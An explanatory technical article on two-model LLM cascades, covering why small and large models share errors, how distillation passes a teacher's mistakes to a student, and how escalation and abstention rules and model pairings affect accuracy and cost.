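The wrong answer keys had made both models look less accurate, their mistakes look more alike, and escalation look less useful. With the keys corrected, escalating every question adds 162 right answers instead of 150.

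The pattern of models' answers can suggest which answer keys might be wrong, but someone has to check the answer itself to confirm it. Land and Bikel's method flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a science test that experts wrote and checked. On these questions, weaker models seemed to guess while stronger ones converged on the same tempting wrong option. A wrong key would produce the same pattern.

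A model can also match wrong answer keys because it has learned them. On the flagged preference questions, Skywork-Reward V2, a model that scores responses, agreed with the key 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suspect that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks, but they couldn't inspect that data. In a cascade, such a model would be credited with a rescue when it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one that matched the key.

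### The same training data

If most web pages say that Venus is the closest planet to Earth, two models trained on those pages may both repeat it. If a fact appears on very few pages, both models have to guess. A direct test would be to train pairs of large language models on the same text and on different text, and compare their mistakes. That would be very expensive, and the most similar experiments used much smaller models.

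*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) trained simple models on credit and census records. Each model predicted something different about the same people, such as whether a loan was good or how large it was. In one condition, all the models learned from the same records. In the other, each learned from a separate sample of the same population. The researchers then divided the rate at which every model was wrong about the same person by the rate expected from independent errors. (In the running example, this ratio is 11% / 4.5%, or about 2.4.)

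Sharing training records generally raised the ratio, even though the models' individual error rates hardly changed. There were exceptions, and the difference faded as the samples grew. Because language models have enormous training sets, two models trained on different samples of the web might make mistakes as similar as those of two models trained on the same sample. Training one of them on a different kind of source might make their mistakes less similar.

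An image-recognition experiment supports this idea. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared a standard image classifier with others of similar accuracy, between 74% and 78%. It measured how often exactly one model in a pair was right, which is the share of rescues and harms together (23% in the running example). When accuracy is fixed, a higher share means fewer shared errors. The share was lowest when the models differed only in their random starting values. It was progressively higher when they differed in training settings, architecture, training objective and dataset, in that order.

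The effect was large enough to be useful. The standard classifier was 76.5% accurate and ALIGN, a model trained very differently, was 75.5% accurate, but combining them raised accuracy to 83.4%. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also found that CLIP, which learned from a separately collected set of images and captions, was better at classifying man-made objects, while the standard classifier was better at nature. Changing only the architecture produced no such split. However, the models with different datasets often had different training objectives too, so data may not explain the whole effect. Commercial language models also probably differ less in their data sources than these image models did.

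For today's language models, the evidence linking training data to shared errors is only correlational. Spiro suggests overlapping web data, similar architectures and similar training on human feedback as reasons why three companies' models made similar forecasting errors, but the study did not test these explanations. A simple test for an individual question is to put the relevant fact in the prompt. If both models then answer correctly, they probably missed it before because they didn't know the fact, not because they couldn't reason with it.

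### A common parent, architecture or training recipe

Two models adapted from the same parent start with the same knowledge and gaps. A shared architecture could also make certain tasks hard for both, as could a shared method of post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In a regression, Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture gave more similar wrong answers, but this is a correlation, and models from one company usually share training data too.

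Experiments that vary the parent model have had mixed results. The tests of shared parents in *Picking on the Same Person* only partly supported the view that systems with shared components fail together more often, though *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites the study as support for it. In the study's image tests, models predicted whether celebrities were wearing earrings or necklaces. Models trained from scratch failed together more often than models adapted from the same parent, CLIP, contrary to what the researchers expected. They suspect that the models trained from scratch had all learned the quirks of one small dataset, while CLIP's much broader training protected the models adapted from it against those quirks.

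Models that shared a parent failed on the same questions more often when only a final layer was trained than when the whole network was adjusted. Further training may therefore make models from the same parent less similar. The language experiments showed a similar pattern, but each task used different texts, so failures could be compared only by group, not by individual question.

To isolate the effect of a parent or recipe, a study would have to change it while keeping the data and accuracy the same. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues came close to this for architecture and found that architecture mattered more than random starting values but less than the training objective or dataset. The effect of a shared post-training recipe on language models' mistakes remains a conjecture.

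### How a student learns from its teacher

Distillation can create overlap more directly, because a small model (the student) trained to imitate the large one (the teacher) may copy its mistakes. The simplest method trains the student on text that the teacher wrote. In a newer method, on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher grades every token, so the student learns from corrections to its own output.

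The grading usually relies on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose the teacher gives the next token x a probability of t(x) and the student gives it s(x). There are two versions, each summed over all possible tokens:

forward KL = sum of t(x) × log(t(x) / s(x))

reverse KL = sum of s(x) × log(s(x) / t(x))

Forward KL weights each token by how often the teacher would choose it, so it trains the student to copy anything the teacher does regularly, including its mistakes. Reverse KL weights each token by how often the student would choose it, so training mostly adjusts things the student already does. If the student never makes a particular mistake, reverse KL does little to introduce it.

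Both versions reach zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The difference is in how fast the student gets there. Let the teacher make a mistake with probability q and the student with probability p. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, show that each method should change the log-odds of the student's mistake, log(p / (1 − p)), at a rate proportional to

forward KL: q − p

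reverse KL: p × (1 − p) × (log-odds of q − log-odds of p)

If the teacher makes the mistake 20% of the time and the student 0.07% of the time, the push is about 0.2 from forward KL and 0.004 from reverse KL, so forward KL's is roughly 50 times stronger. Li and colleagues measured speeds that did not follow the formula closely, and they rely on it only for the direction and end point of the change.

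### Planting a mistake in the teacher

To test this, Li and colleagues trained models to score eight shopping results or product reviews and return the scores as a list. They then trained the teachers to end the list after the seventh item about a fifth of the time. The students almost never made this mistake before distillation. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to the student's error rate. Both KL methods ran for 42 training steps.

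| Student and teacher | Teacher's error rate | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Training on the teacher's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, Qwen3 4B | 19.4% | +13.4 | under 0.05 | +19.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | +19.6 | 0 | +19.2 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, Qwen3.5 9B | 22.0% | +19.7 | under 0.05 | +20.5 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, Qwen3.5 9B | 22.0% | +16.4 | 0 | +23.2 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, Qwen3.5 9B | 22.0% | +14.8 | −0.1 | +22.6 |
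| Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3.1 32B | 20.8% | +23.4 | 0 | +20.0 |

Training on the teacher's text, the simplest method, passed nearly all of the teacher's error on to the student. Forward KL passed on most of it, and reverse KL passed on almost none. Li and colleagues found the same difference between forward and reverse KL when the teacher repeated an item in the list, and with two kinds of mistake in database queries.

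They also tested this explanation directly. They increased the strength of reverse KL's push to match forward KL's, without changing its direction, only at the point where the student either ends the list or continues it. The error then passed to the student in every run, with both pairs of models they tried. This is strong evidence that the weakness of the push had protected the students.

That protection was fragile:

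- With five times as much training, three of eight Qwen3 students learned the mistake under reverse KL, at about the teacher's rate.
- If a Qwen3 student already made the mistake in as few as 0.11% of its answers, reverse KL raised its error rate to at least half the teacher's within the original 42 steps. A student that started at 1.3% gained 19.8 points.
- A common habit could carry a rare one with it. When a student often ran past the end of the list, the teacher's corrections also taught it to stop too early, adding 9 points. A teacher without the planted mistake corrected the overrun without this side effect.
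- A variant that pushes the student beyond the teacher made things worse once the mistake had started to spread. The student that started at 1.3% gained 48.1 points instead of 19.8.

The second condition is probably the most relevant to commercial models. A small general-purpose model already makes most kinds of mistake occasionally, so reverse KL may do little to stop it from learning its teacher's mistakes. In another experiment, with a much larger training budget, students did adopt phrases from their teacher that they had never produced before.

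Still, these results don't directly show that the teacher and student fail on the same inputs. Li and colleagues planted the mistake in lists chosen at random and measured only how often students made it. If the teacher and student each cut 20% of lists short, independently and at random, both would fail on only 4% of them. Their errors would be uncorrelated even though the student had learned the mistake from the teacher. The mistake could also disappear in tests where each model always chose its most probable token. With Qwen3, such tests showed almost no problem, although students made the mistake at the teacher's rate in sampled answers.

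Teachers may be more likely to pass on mistakes that occur naturally. In *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026), Zhan, Jing and colleagues compared students' right and wrong solutions to the same question and checked which the teacher graded higher. On SuperGPQA, a hard knowledge test, Qwen3 teachers graded the wrong solutions higher for 60–66% of questions. Larger teachers were little better, and sometimes worse. The grades are added up over a whole solution, so differences in length may explain some of these results.

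### Copying mistakes on particular inputs

In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) checked whether students copied their teachers' mistakes on the same inputs. Their models judged whether jets, the sprays of particles from collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, came from top quarks. They distilled six teachers into five kinds of student and trained a twin of each student without a teacher. They set each model's threshold so that it accepted half of the real top-quark jets, then counted how many jets from other sources it also accepted.

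In all 30 pairs, the distilled student repeated its teacher's mistakes on 6 to 67 more jets than its twin did. But it also made 74 to 203 fewer mistakes than its twin on the jets that the teacher got right. The following figures are for the strongest teacher as the large model and a student called Transformer as the small model.

| Jets wrongly accepted | Student without a teacher | Distilled student |
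|---|---|---|
| By both models (shared errors) | 211 | 235 |
| By the student only (rescues) | 303 | 100 |
| Total for the student | 514 | 335 |
| Share the teacher would correct | 59% | 30% |

Distillation made the student much better on its own but left fewer mistakes for the teacher to correct. The number of jets that both models got wrong rose slightly, from 211 to 235, so a perfect escalation rule would do slightly better on these jets with a student trained without a teacher. A cascade that rarely escalates would probably still benefit from distillation, because most of its answers come from the student. One that escalates often would benefit less.

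Distillation caused some of the overlap between students' mistakes and their teachers'. Agarwal and colleagues looked at jets on which two teachers disagreed, and found that a student was more likely to accept such a jet wrongly if it had learned from the teacher that accepted it. Better students might also make mistakes more like their teacher's because only the hardest jets are left, but that wouldn't explain the difference between the two teachers' students.

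The direction of this effect could well be the same in language models, but its size may differ. These students had about 200,000 parameters, made a single yes-or-no decision, and learned from the true labels as well as from the teacher. A student trained without true labels has less opportunity to avoid its teacher's mistakes. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, analyse an extreme case mathematically. Their teacher can't represent one factor that affects the right answer, and the student learns only from the teacher. As that factor becomes more important, the student's true error rises, but how closely it matches the teacher stays exactly the same. A developer who checks only that match would therefore miss the problem. If the student fails to match the teacher, the more likely cause is that the student is too small.

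*EchoDistill* (2026), a study of audio models, gives a less clear result. In it, a model given noisy recordings learned from a version of itself given clean ones. On questions the teacher got wrong, the student gave the same wrong answer 34% of the time and the right answer 42% of the time. A model trained by a standard method without this teacher got 43% of the same questions right, so the teacher's mistakes did little measurable harm to the student's accuracy.

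A cascade can also create shared errors by showing the large model the small model's work. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) had a teacher model continue a student model's incorrect solutions. As the teacher was given more of the incorrect solution, the share of continuations that reached the right answer fell from 82% to 29%, and the share that ended with the student's wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%. The teacher could still find mistakes when asked to look for them, and 73–81% of the ones it flagged were real. Continuing a solution is different from reading someone else's, but sending the large model only the question is safer.

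### Which shared errors would a different model remove?

Changing the model can't fix a wrong answer key. After the operator in the running example corrects the key, 90 shared errors remain. Suppose the operator gives those 90 questions to an equally accurate large model from an unrelated developer, and it gets about 30 right. The current large model should answer them again, because some of its mistakes may have been due to chance. If it gets 12 right the second time, the change of model accounts for only about 18 of the 30.

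The unrelated model also misses the other 60. These questions may be too hard for models of this ability, or they may depend on information that is missing or wrong on the public web. Another model with similar ability and training data is unlikely to help much, but a stronger model or a reliable source in the prompt might. For legal questions, Manrique and colleagues likewise expect improvement to come from better models or from grounding answers in sources, not from asking more models to vote.

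Changing the model can remove overlap like that on the 18 questions. The overlap may come from a common parent, a similar training recipe, distillation or different strengths, and this test can't distinguish between these causes. Showing that distillation was responsible would require an otherwise identical small model trained without the large one, which usually only the developer could make. The jet experiment shows that distillation can cause such overlap, while the evidence about shared developers and recipes is mostly correlational. A model from a different company may therefore still make the same mistakes.

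## Can a better rule for when to escalate recover the loss?

An operator who can't replace either model can still change the rule that chooses which questions to escalate. In the running example, the cascade escalates 400 questions and makes 190 mistakes. On 80 of these, the other model had the right answer. The cascade failed to escalate 60 rescues, which only the large model gets right, and escalated 20 harms, which only the small model gets right. A perfect rule would avoid all 80 mistakes and raise accuracy from 81% to the ceiling of 89%. No rule can fix the other 110, which are shared errors, because both models get those questions wrong.

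A perfect rule would also need only 190 calls to the large model. The present rule makes 400, and 250 of them have no effect on accuracy. The lost gain, now 5 points, would become negative. The forecast from the large model's overall accuracy would be 700 + 0.85 × 190 correct answers, or about 86%, but the large model would be right on every question it received, so the actual accuracy would be 89%.

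### The optimal rule

Suppose a mistake costs the operator 1 unit and a call to the large model costs c units. If a mistake costs 50 cents and a call costs 5 cents, c is 0.1. Let s(x) and l(x) again be the two models' chances of missing question x. Keeping the small model's answer has an expected cost of s(x), and escalating has an expected cost of l(x) + c. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

s(x) − l(x) > c

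Escalating is worthwhile only when the large model's chance of being right exceeds the small model's by more than the cost of the call. The decision on one question doesn't affect any other, so choosing the lower-cost option each time also minimises the total cost. Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that this rule is optimal, and that a wrong decision adds the distance between s(x) − l(x) and c to the total, so misjudging a borderline question adds little.

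An operator with a fixed budget instead of a known price can adjust c until the rule escalates as many questions as the budget allows.

The same costs can show whether a cascade is worth running. With c at 0.1, the running example's cascade costs 190 + 0.1 × 400 = 230 units per 1,000 questions, ignoring the small model's own price. Keeping every answer costs 300 units, and escalating every question costs 150 + 100 = 250. The cascade is the cheapest of the three only while c is between about 0.07 and 0.28. Below that range, escalating every question is cheapest, and above it, keeping every answer is. A perfect rule would cost 110 + 0.1 × 190 = 129 units.

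The optimal rule is hard to apply because it requires l(x) before the cascade has called the large model. Most cascades ignore l(x) and use the small model's confidence alone. This comes close to the optimal rule when the least confident answers also gain the most from escalation.

### Where confidence alone fails

Jitkrittum and colleagues used image classifiers to build three situations in which relying on the small model's confidence alone should do badly. In the first, the large model was a dog specialist, trained on every available dog photo but only 4% or 2% of the other photos, while the small model was trained on everything. A rule based on the small model's confidence escalated many photos that the large model was worse at classifying. A rule that compared both models' confidence did much better because it escalated mainly dogs. That rule is no use in a working cascade, since it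 runs the large model on every photo, but it shows how much knowing the large model's confidence could help. When the large model was also trained on everything, knowing its confidence helped very little.

In the second situation, some categories had random labels in the training data. Both models did equally badly on those categories, and the small model's confidence was low, so the usual rule escalated images that the large model couldn't classify either. Of the three situations, this is the closest to the problem of shared errors.

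In the third situation, some categories were rare in training but as common as any other in the test. The larger model did better on these categories, but the small model's confidence did not reflect this.

In each situation, the researchers also trained a very small network to predict the benefit of escalation from the small model's output alone. One version learned from examples marked +1 for a rescue, −1 for a harm and 0 for everything else. These learned rules worked better than escalating based on confidence in all three situations. With the random labels, they learned not to escalate images where the small model's confidence was extremely low, whereas a confidence threshold would escalate them.

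If nothing in the small model's output helps to predict the large model's mistakes, a learned rule's best estimate of l(x) is the same for every question, and the rule reduces to using confidence. A learned rule can also fit its training examples too closely. When the specialist had trained on 8% of the other photos, its strengths were harder to predict, and a learned rule that did well on its training images did poorly on new ones.

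### What an escalation score has to separate

Bouchard derived a formula for how much a score can contribute. Imagine sorting all the questions by the small model's score and escalating the lowest 1%, then the lowest 2%, and so on up to 100%. At each rate, compare the cascade's accuracy with that of a cascade that escalates the same number of questions at random. The average gain over all these rates is

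G(small) − G(large), where G = a × (1 − a) × (AUROC − 0.5)

Here a is the accuracy of the model in question. Both AUROCs use the small model's score. The first measures how well that score separates the small model's right answers from its wrong ones. The second measures how well it separates the questions the large model would get right from those it would get wrong.

The formula follows from the covariance identity, by which the gain over random escalation at any one rate is Cov(D, S) − Cov(D, L). The derivation has three steps:

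1. Give each question a rank between 0 (lowest score) and 1 (highest). A question with rank 0.3 escalates at every rate above 30%, so averaging over all rates replaces D with 1 minus the rank.
2. The covariance between a model's right answers and the rank is a × (1 − a) times the difference in average rank between its right and wrong answers.
3. That difference in average rank equals AUROC − 0.5.

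In the running example, the small model's accuracy is 70% and the large model's is 85%. Suppose the score predicts the small model's correctness with an AUROC of 0.80. G(small) is then 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.30, or 6.3 points. If the score's AUROC for the large model's correctness is 0.60, G(large) is 0.85 × 0.15 × 0.10, or 1.3 points, and the gain is 5.0 points. If the large model's AUROC is 0.75 instead, G(large) is 3.2 points and the gain falls to 3.1 points. An operator who measured only the small model's AUROC would see no difference between the two cases, because it is 0.80 in both.

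Making the small model's confidence more accurate can therefore recover only part of the loss. Suppose the score ranked all 300 of the small model's mistakes below its 700 right answers, in random order within each group. G(small) would reach its maximum of 10.5 points. But those 300 questions include 110 of the large model's 150 mistakes, so the score would also predict the large model's correctness, with an AUROC of about 0.75, and the gain would be about 7.3 points. Escalating all the rescues first and all the harms last would gain 9.6 points.

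One well-developed method targets only the first AUROC. In *I Know What I Don't Know*, Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025) gave a small model extra training that raised its confidence in right answers and spread its probabilities evenly across the options when it was wrong. They report large improvements on image and language tasks. They assume that the small model also makes every mistake the large one makes, so there are no harms. Even under that assumption, the method lowers confidence on shared errors as well as on rescues, and a cascade would escalate both.

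### Real and simulated scores

Bouchard measured both AUROCs in the experiments on cascade length, which used eight models ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The experiments compared nine escalation scores. For each score, Bouchard used half of the questions to choose the models and thresholds at 500 different budgets and the other half to test those choices, and repeated this for 50 random splits. The table gives results for one simple score, the average gap between the probabilities of the top two tokens.

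| Benchmark | AUROC, small model | AUROC, large model | Gain over random escalation, points | Gain over best affordable single model, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.79 | 0.68 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.70 | 0.62 | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.68 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 8.2 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 0.76 | 0.67 | 1.9 | 7.1 |

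On mathematics, the score predicted the large model's mistakes almost as well as the small model's, and choosing which questions to escalate by score was barely better than choosing them at random.

The last column averages over budgets and the column before it averages over escalation rates, so the two are not strictly comparable. Still, the difference between them suggests that much of a cascade's advantage has little to do with the score. When a budget falls between the prices of two models, an operator who uses only one model can afford only the cheaper one. A cascade can spend the remaining money on some calls to the better model, even if it escalates at random.

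Bouchard tested the effect of shared difficulty directly by simulating scores. Each simulated score predicted its own model's correctness with an AUROC of 0.9, higher than any real score achieved. The scores ranged from ones that depended only on whether their own model was right to ones that depended as much as possible on how many of the other seven models missed the question.

As the scores shifted towards shared difficulty, the gain over random escalation fell on every benchmark. For two-model cascades on MMLU, the AUROC for the large model's correctness rose from 0.66 to 0.89 and the gain fell from 4.3 points to 1.3. On SimpleQA, the gain fell from 3.5 points to −1.6, so a score with an AUROC of 0.9 did worse than random escalation.

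The factor a × (1 − a) helps explain how that can happen. It is largest for a model that is right half the time and shrinks towards zero for one that is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. On SimpleQA, the cheapest model got 4.4% of the questions right and the most accurate one got 38.2%, so for that pair, predicting the large model's mistakes counts almost six times as much as predicting the small model's. When the small model is nearly always wrong, almost any question is worth escalating. The best ones to escalate are those the large model is most likely to answer correctly, but a confidence rule leaves them until last.

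Bouchard built the simulated scores from the known answers, and the comparison between the small model's own correctness and the difficulty shared by both models used only one random draw. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its size.

### Training the rule on both models' answers

The optimal rule needs an estimate of the difference between the two models, which an operator can get by training a predictor on questions that both have answered. Two of Bouchard's nine scores were trained this way. Each can be paired with another score that used the same information but was trained to predict only whether the small model was right, so comparing the two isolates the effect of changing the target. One pair used the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and the other used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the text of the question and answer. The figures are gains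 over the best affordable single model, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Best untrained score | Token probabilities, trained on small model's correctness | Token probabilities, trained on difference | Embeddings, trained on small model's correctness | Embeddings, trained on difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.93 | 3.90 | 3.89 | 2.33 | 2.30 |
| TriviaQA | 6.50 | 6.61 | 6.62 | 5.27 | 7.20 |
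| MATH | 2.81 | 2.44 | 3.02 | 2.13 | 3.46 |
| SimpleQA | 8.22 | 7.45 | 7.79 | 6.18 | 7.60 |
| LiveCodeBench | 7.09 | 5.98 | 6.48 | 4.65 | 7.32 |

Changing the training target made little difference on MMLU. On the other four benchmarks, it added at most 0.6 points with token probabilities and 1.3 to 2.7 points with embeddings. Embeddings may benefit more because they contain information about a question's subject, and the large model may be better at some subjects than others. Compared with the best score that needs no training, which is the more relevant baseline for an operator, the best score trained on the difference gained 0.2 to 0.7 points on three benchmarks and lost up to 0.4 points on the other two.

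Wang and colleagues split the difference into its two parts. Their method, Signed Rescue Routing, trains one predictor for rescues and another for harms, then escalates the questions with the highest value of

chance of a rescue − chance of a harm

This is the same quantity as in the optimal rule, because rescues minus harms equals the large model's right answers minus the small model's.

They prove by an exchange argument that, with a budget for k calls, escalating the k questions with the highest expected gain gives the highest expected accuracy. If another policy escalates question A but not question B, and B has the higher expected gain, swapping them raises the expected number of right answers. Repeating such swaps until none is left results in escalating the k questions with the highest expected gain.

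The proposition is sound, but the measured results are weak evidence because the paper's tables contradict each other. The paper reports that when the method escalated 25% of the questions, 69% of those escalations were rescues. That would be 17.25% of all questions, but only 12.4% could be rescued. After the reported harms are subtracted, those escalations should have raised accuracy by 14.7 points, but the reported rise was 5.8. The paper also reports 71.1% accuracy for a perfect rule at that budget, but escalating every question that could be rescued would take only 12.4% of the questions and give 74.2%.

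The way the predictors were trained also distorts their probabilities. Because rescues and harms are both rare, Wang and colleagues gave each kind of event extra weight in inverse proportion to its frequency. This inflates the predicted odds by a factor of about 7 for rescues and 18 for harms. A question with a 20% chance of a rescue and a 10% chance of a harm would get predictions of about 64% and 66%, so the method would rank it as slightly harmful to escalate when it is clearly worth escalating. An operator who copies the method would need to correct the probabilities before subtracting them.

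Harms are also hard to learn from because there are so few. In the running example, 1,000 marked questions contain only 40.

### Predicting the large model's confidence

Another approach is to estimate how well the large model will answer a question before calling it. Warren and Dras (2025), in *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, did this for a cascade from Llama 2 13B to Llama 2 70B. They ran the large model once on a set of training questions, sorted its answers into ten groups by how uncertain it was, and recorded its accuracy in each group. They then trained a proxy, a language model less than a hundredth the size of the small one, to predict that accuracy from the text of the question alone.

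A language model processes text in layers, and normally only the last layer's probabilities are used. Warren and Dras also took provisional probabilities from the small model's earlier layers, which show whether it settled on an option early or switched later. A simple classifier combined all of this information to predict rescues, without accounting for harms.

The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over all escalation rates. The last column replaces the proxy's prediction with the large model's real confidence, which a working cascade would not have.

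| Benchmark | Random | Small model's top probability | Small model's layers | Layers and proxy | Layers and real confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 76.4 | 77.6 | 78.9 | 78.4 | 78.3 |
| Easier science (ARC-Easy) | 82.5 | 87.1 | 87.5 | 87.7 | 87.7 |
| Harder science (ARC-Challenge) | 67.7 | 70.8 | 71.6 | 72.2 | 72.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 52.9 | 54.1 | 54.4 | 55.4 | 55.9 |
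| Common sense (CSQA) | 46.5 | 50.3 | 51.9 | 51.7 | 52.8 |

Using the small model's layers raised accuracy on every benchmark, by 0.3 to 1.6 points. Adding the proxy gained at most 1 point more, and it slightly lowered accuracy on BoolQ and CSQA. A better proxy would not have helped much, since even using the large model's real confidence instead added at most 1.1 points.

Small gains in accuracy can still save a useful amount of money. The full system escalated only 15% of the BoolQ questions to match a cascade that escalated 40% by top probability, which reduced the total computing cost by 42.5%. In nine other comparisons, the savings ranged from 5.8% to 29.4%. But BoolQ is one of the benchmarks where the system did better without the proxy, so the largest saving doesn't show that predicting the large model's confidence helps. Both models are also old and from the same family, and the proxy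 might help more with a pair that has different strengths.

### More models and repeated checks

A third model might correct some of the mistakes that the first two share, but longer cascades rarely did better in Bouchard's comparisons. Overfitting is part of the reason. Allowing more models can never lower the score on the questions used to choose the cascade, because the two-model cascades remain available. Longer cascades often won on those questions by small margins that did not carry over to new ones. But even when Bouchard chose and tested cascades on the same questions, which removes the penalty for overfitting, a third model added at most 0.9 points at any budget. Changing the spacing of the models' prices made little difference with real scores.

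When the simulated scores reflected only each model's own correctness, adding a third model helped on four benchmarks, but only by 0.4 to 1.1 points. That gain disappears when the scores reflect shared difficulty, probably in part because the first stage has already kept the questions with high scores. The second model gives the remaining questions similar scores, which separate its right answers from its wrong ones less well. On MMLU, the AUROC of the second model's score on the questions that reached it fell from 0.89 to 0.79 as the simulated scores shifted towards shared difficulty.

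Repeated checks have a similar problem. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyses systems that return an answer only if a verifier, a model that accepts or rejects answers, accepts it several times in a row. Some wrong answers are easy to catch, and others pass nearly every time. The first few checks remove the easy ones, so the wrong answers that remain are mostly ones the verifier is bad at catching.

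In one of Han's examples, half of the answers are right to begin with, and each check accepts every right answer and an average of 30% of the wrong ones. If the checks were independent, 99.8% of the answers that passed five of them would be right. With a correlation of 0.3 between any two verdicts on the same wrong answer, the figure is 95.3%. If a tenth of the wrong answers pass every check, the figure cannot exceed 91%, however many checks are run. Extra checks can lower the share of returned answers that are right when the verifier also rejects some right answers. In another example, that share peaks at 79% after five checks and falls to 62% after twenty. These numbers come from a mathematical model, which Han tested only on simulated data.

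The running example's cascade keeps 80 of the small model's mistakes because the small model was confident about them. For the same reason, having it recheck those answers would probably catch few of the mistakes.

### Declining to answer

When both models are likely to be wrong, a system can abstain by returning no answer and perhaps passing the question to a person. If abstaining carries a penalty of u units, the optimal rule has a third option, and the operator should choose the smallest of s(x) for keeping, l(x) + c for escalating, and u for abstaining.

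In many systems, only the last model can abstain, by which point the operator has already paid to run it. Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025), in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, let the small model abstain as well, which exploits the two models' tendency to fail on the same queries. The system compares the small model's confidence with two thresholds. It keeps the answer if confidence is above the higher threshold, escalates if it is between the two, and abstains without calling the large model if it is below the lower one.

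The saving depends on how well the small model's confidence predicts that the large model would abstain too. In an example from Zellinger and colleagues, the large model would abstain on 30% of questions. The small model stops a fifth of these before they reach the large model, and the large model would have abstained on 80% of the questions it stops. The small model therefore stops 7.5% of all questions, at about a tenth of the usual cost each. The total cost falls by 6.75%, and the abstention rate rises from 30% to 31.5%.

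They tested 16 pairs of models on six benchmarks and compared early abstention with abstention by the large model only. Their overall penalty was a weighted sum of errors, computing and abstentions, averaged over many possible weights. Early abstention lowered this penalty by 2.2% on average. The penalty fell most on a summarisation task, by 7.3%, but rose by 2.0% on TriviaQA. The benefit was greatest when computing had a high weight and abstaining had a low one.

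Computing costs fell by 13.0% and the average error rate fell by a relative 5.0%, from 13.7% to 13.0%, while the abstention rate rose by 4.1 percentage points. The systems therefore gave up about 3 percentage points of right answers to avoid less than 1 point of wrong ones, and most of the benefit was the lower computing cost. That may be a good trade for a company with staff to handle the unanswered questions, but it is a poor one for a service whose users expect an answer every time.

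In the running example, suppose the 100 questions with the lowest confidence consist of 45 shared errors, 30 rescues, 5 harms and 20 questions that both models get right. The large model would miss 50 of them. With c at 0.1, escalating one of these questions carries an average penalty of 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 units, so abstaining is better if its penalty is less than 60% of the penalty for a mistake. If the cascade abstained on all 100, it would make 300 calls to the large model instead of 400. It would answer 900 questions, 760 right and 140 wrong, so its error rate on the questions it answers would fall from 19% to 15.6%. The other 65 shared errors would still reach users as wrong answers, and the 45 in the withheld group would still need a person or a different model to answer them.

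## How should the two models be chosen?

No escalation rule can correct a question that both models get wrong, but a different model sometimes can. Benchmark scores don't reveal which one, so an operator has to test the candidates together:

1. Collect a random sample of questions from real use, and have people establish the right answers.
2. Run every candidate model on every question, with the prompts and settings planned for the working system. Record each answer, its escalation score, its cost and the time it took.
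3. Divide the questions at random into two halves. For every pair of models, try all the thresholds on the first half and keep the one that gives the highest accuracy within the budget.
4. Fix those thresholds and compare the pairs' accuracy and cost on the second half.
5. Include each model on its own as a rival.
6. Repeat the test whenever a developer updates one of the models or changes its price.

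The second step requires each model to answer each question only once. With eight candidates and 1,000 questions, that makes 8,000 answers. From these, the operator can calculate how any of the 28 pairs would have performed at any threshold. Bouchard compared cascades this way.

Recording the cost of each answer is better than multiplying an average price by the escalation rate, because escalated questions may cost more or less than average. In Bouchard's programming tests, the correlation between the small model's confidence and the cost of the large model's answer typically had a magnitude of about 0.3. On short factual questions, it was only 0.06.

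The winner of a large comparison will look slightly better than it is, even on the second half of the data. A later sample of real questions gives a fairer estimate of its accuracy.

A cascade should be compared with cheap single models as well as expensive ones. Rao and Callison-Burch report a cascade that beat the best expensive language model by 3.7 points on HelpSteer2 but scored 1.4 points less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, a cheaper model, alone. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, the cascade for one type of hallucination scored 0.7 points more than its best member but 7.1 points less than GPT-6 Sol alone.

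That study also found that no single configuration suited every type of hallucination. For one type, the best cascade never used its third model, while for another, the second model passed about half of its items to the third. An operator whose users ask several very different kinds of question should therefore test each kind separately, if there are enough examples.

After an update, the operator can reuse the recorded answers of every model that hasn't changed, but needs to reset the threshold even if only the large model is new, because the best threshold depends on both. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration*, propose a shortcut. They rescale each model's confidence with a single number so that it matches the model's actual accuracy, and keep the small model's answer if its confidence is at least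 as high as the large model's overall accuracy. Replacing a model then requires only a new scaling number and a new accuracy figure. But the shortcut assumes that the large model does equally well whatever the small model's confidence, which adverse selection makes unlikely. It could provide a starting threshold, but the operator would still need to test the two models together.

### A choice between two large models

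Suppose the operator in the running example keeps the small model and the same 400 escalated questions but can replace the large model. The current large model, A, is 85% accurate. The alternative, B, comes from another model family and is only 83% accurate, but it gets 80 of the escalated questions wrong, compared with 110 for A.

With B, the cascade gets 520 of the kept questions and 320 of the escalated ones right, for an accuracy of 84%, compared with 81% with A. A forecast from overall accuracy would have ranked the two cascades wrongly, at about 86% with A and 85% with B. B's conditional error rate is 20%, only 3 points above its overall rate, so its lost gain is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points, compared with 5 for A.

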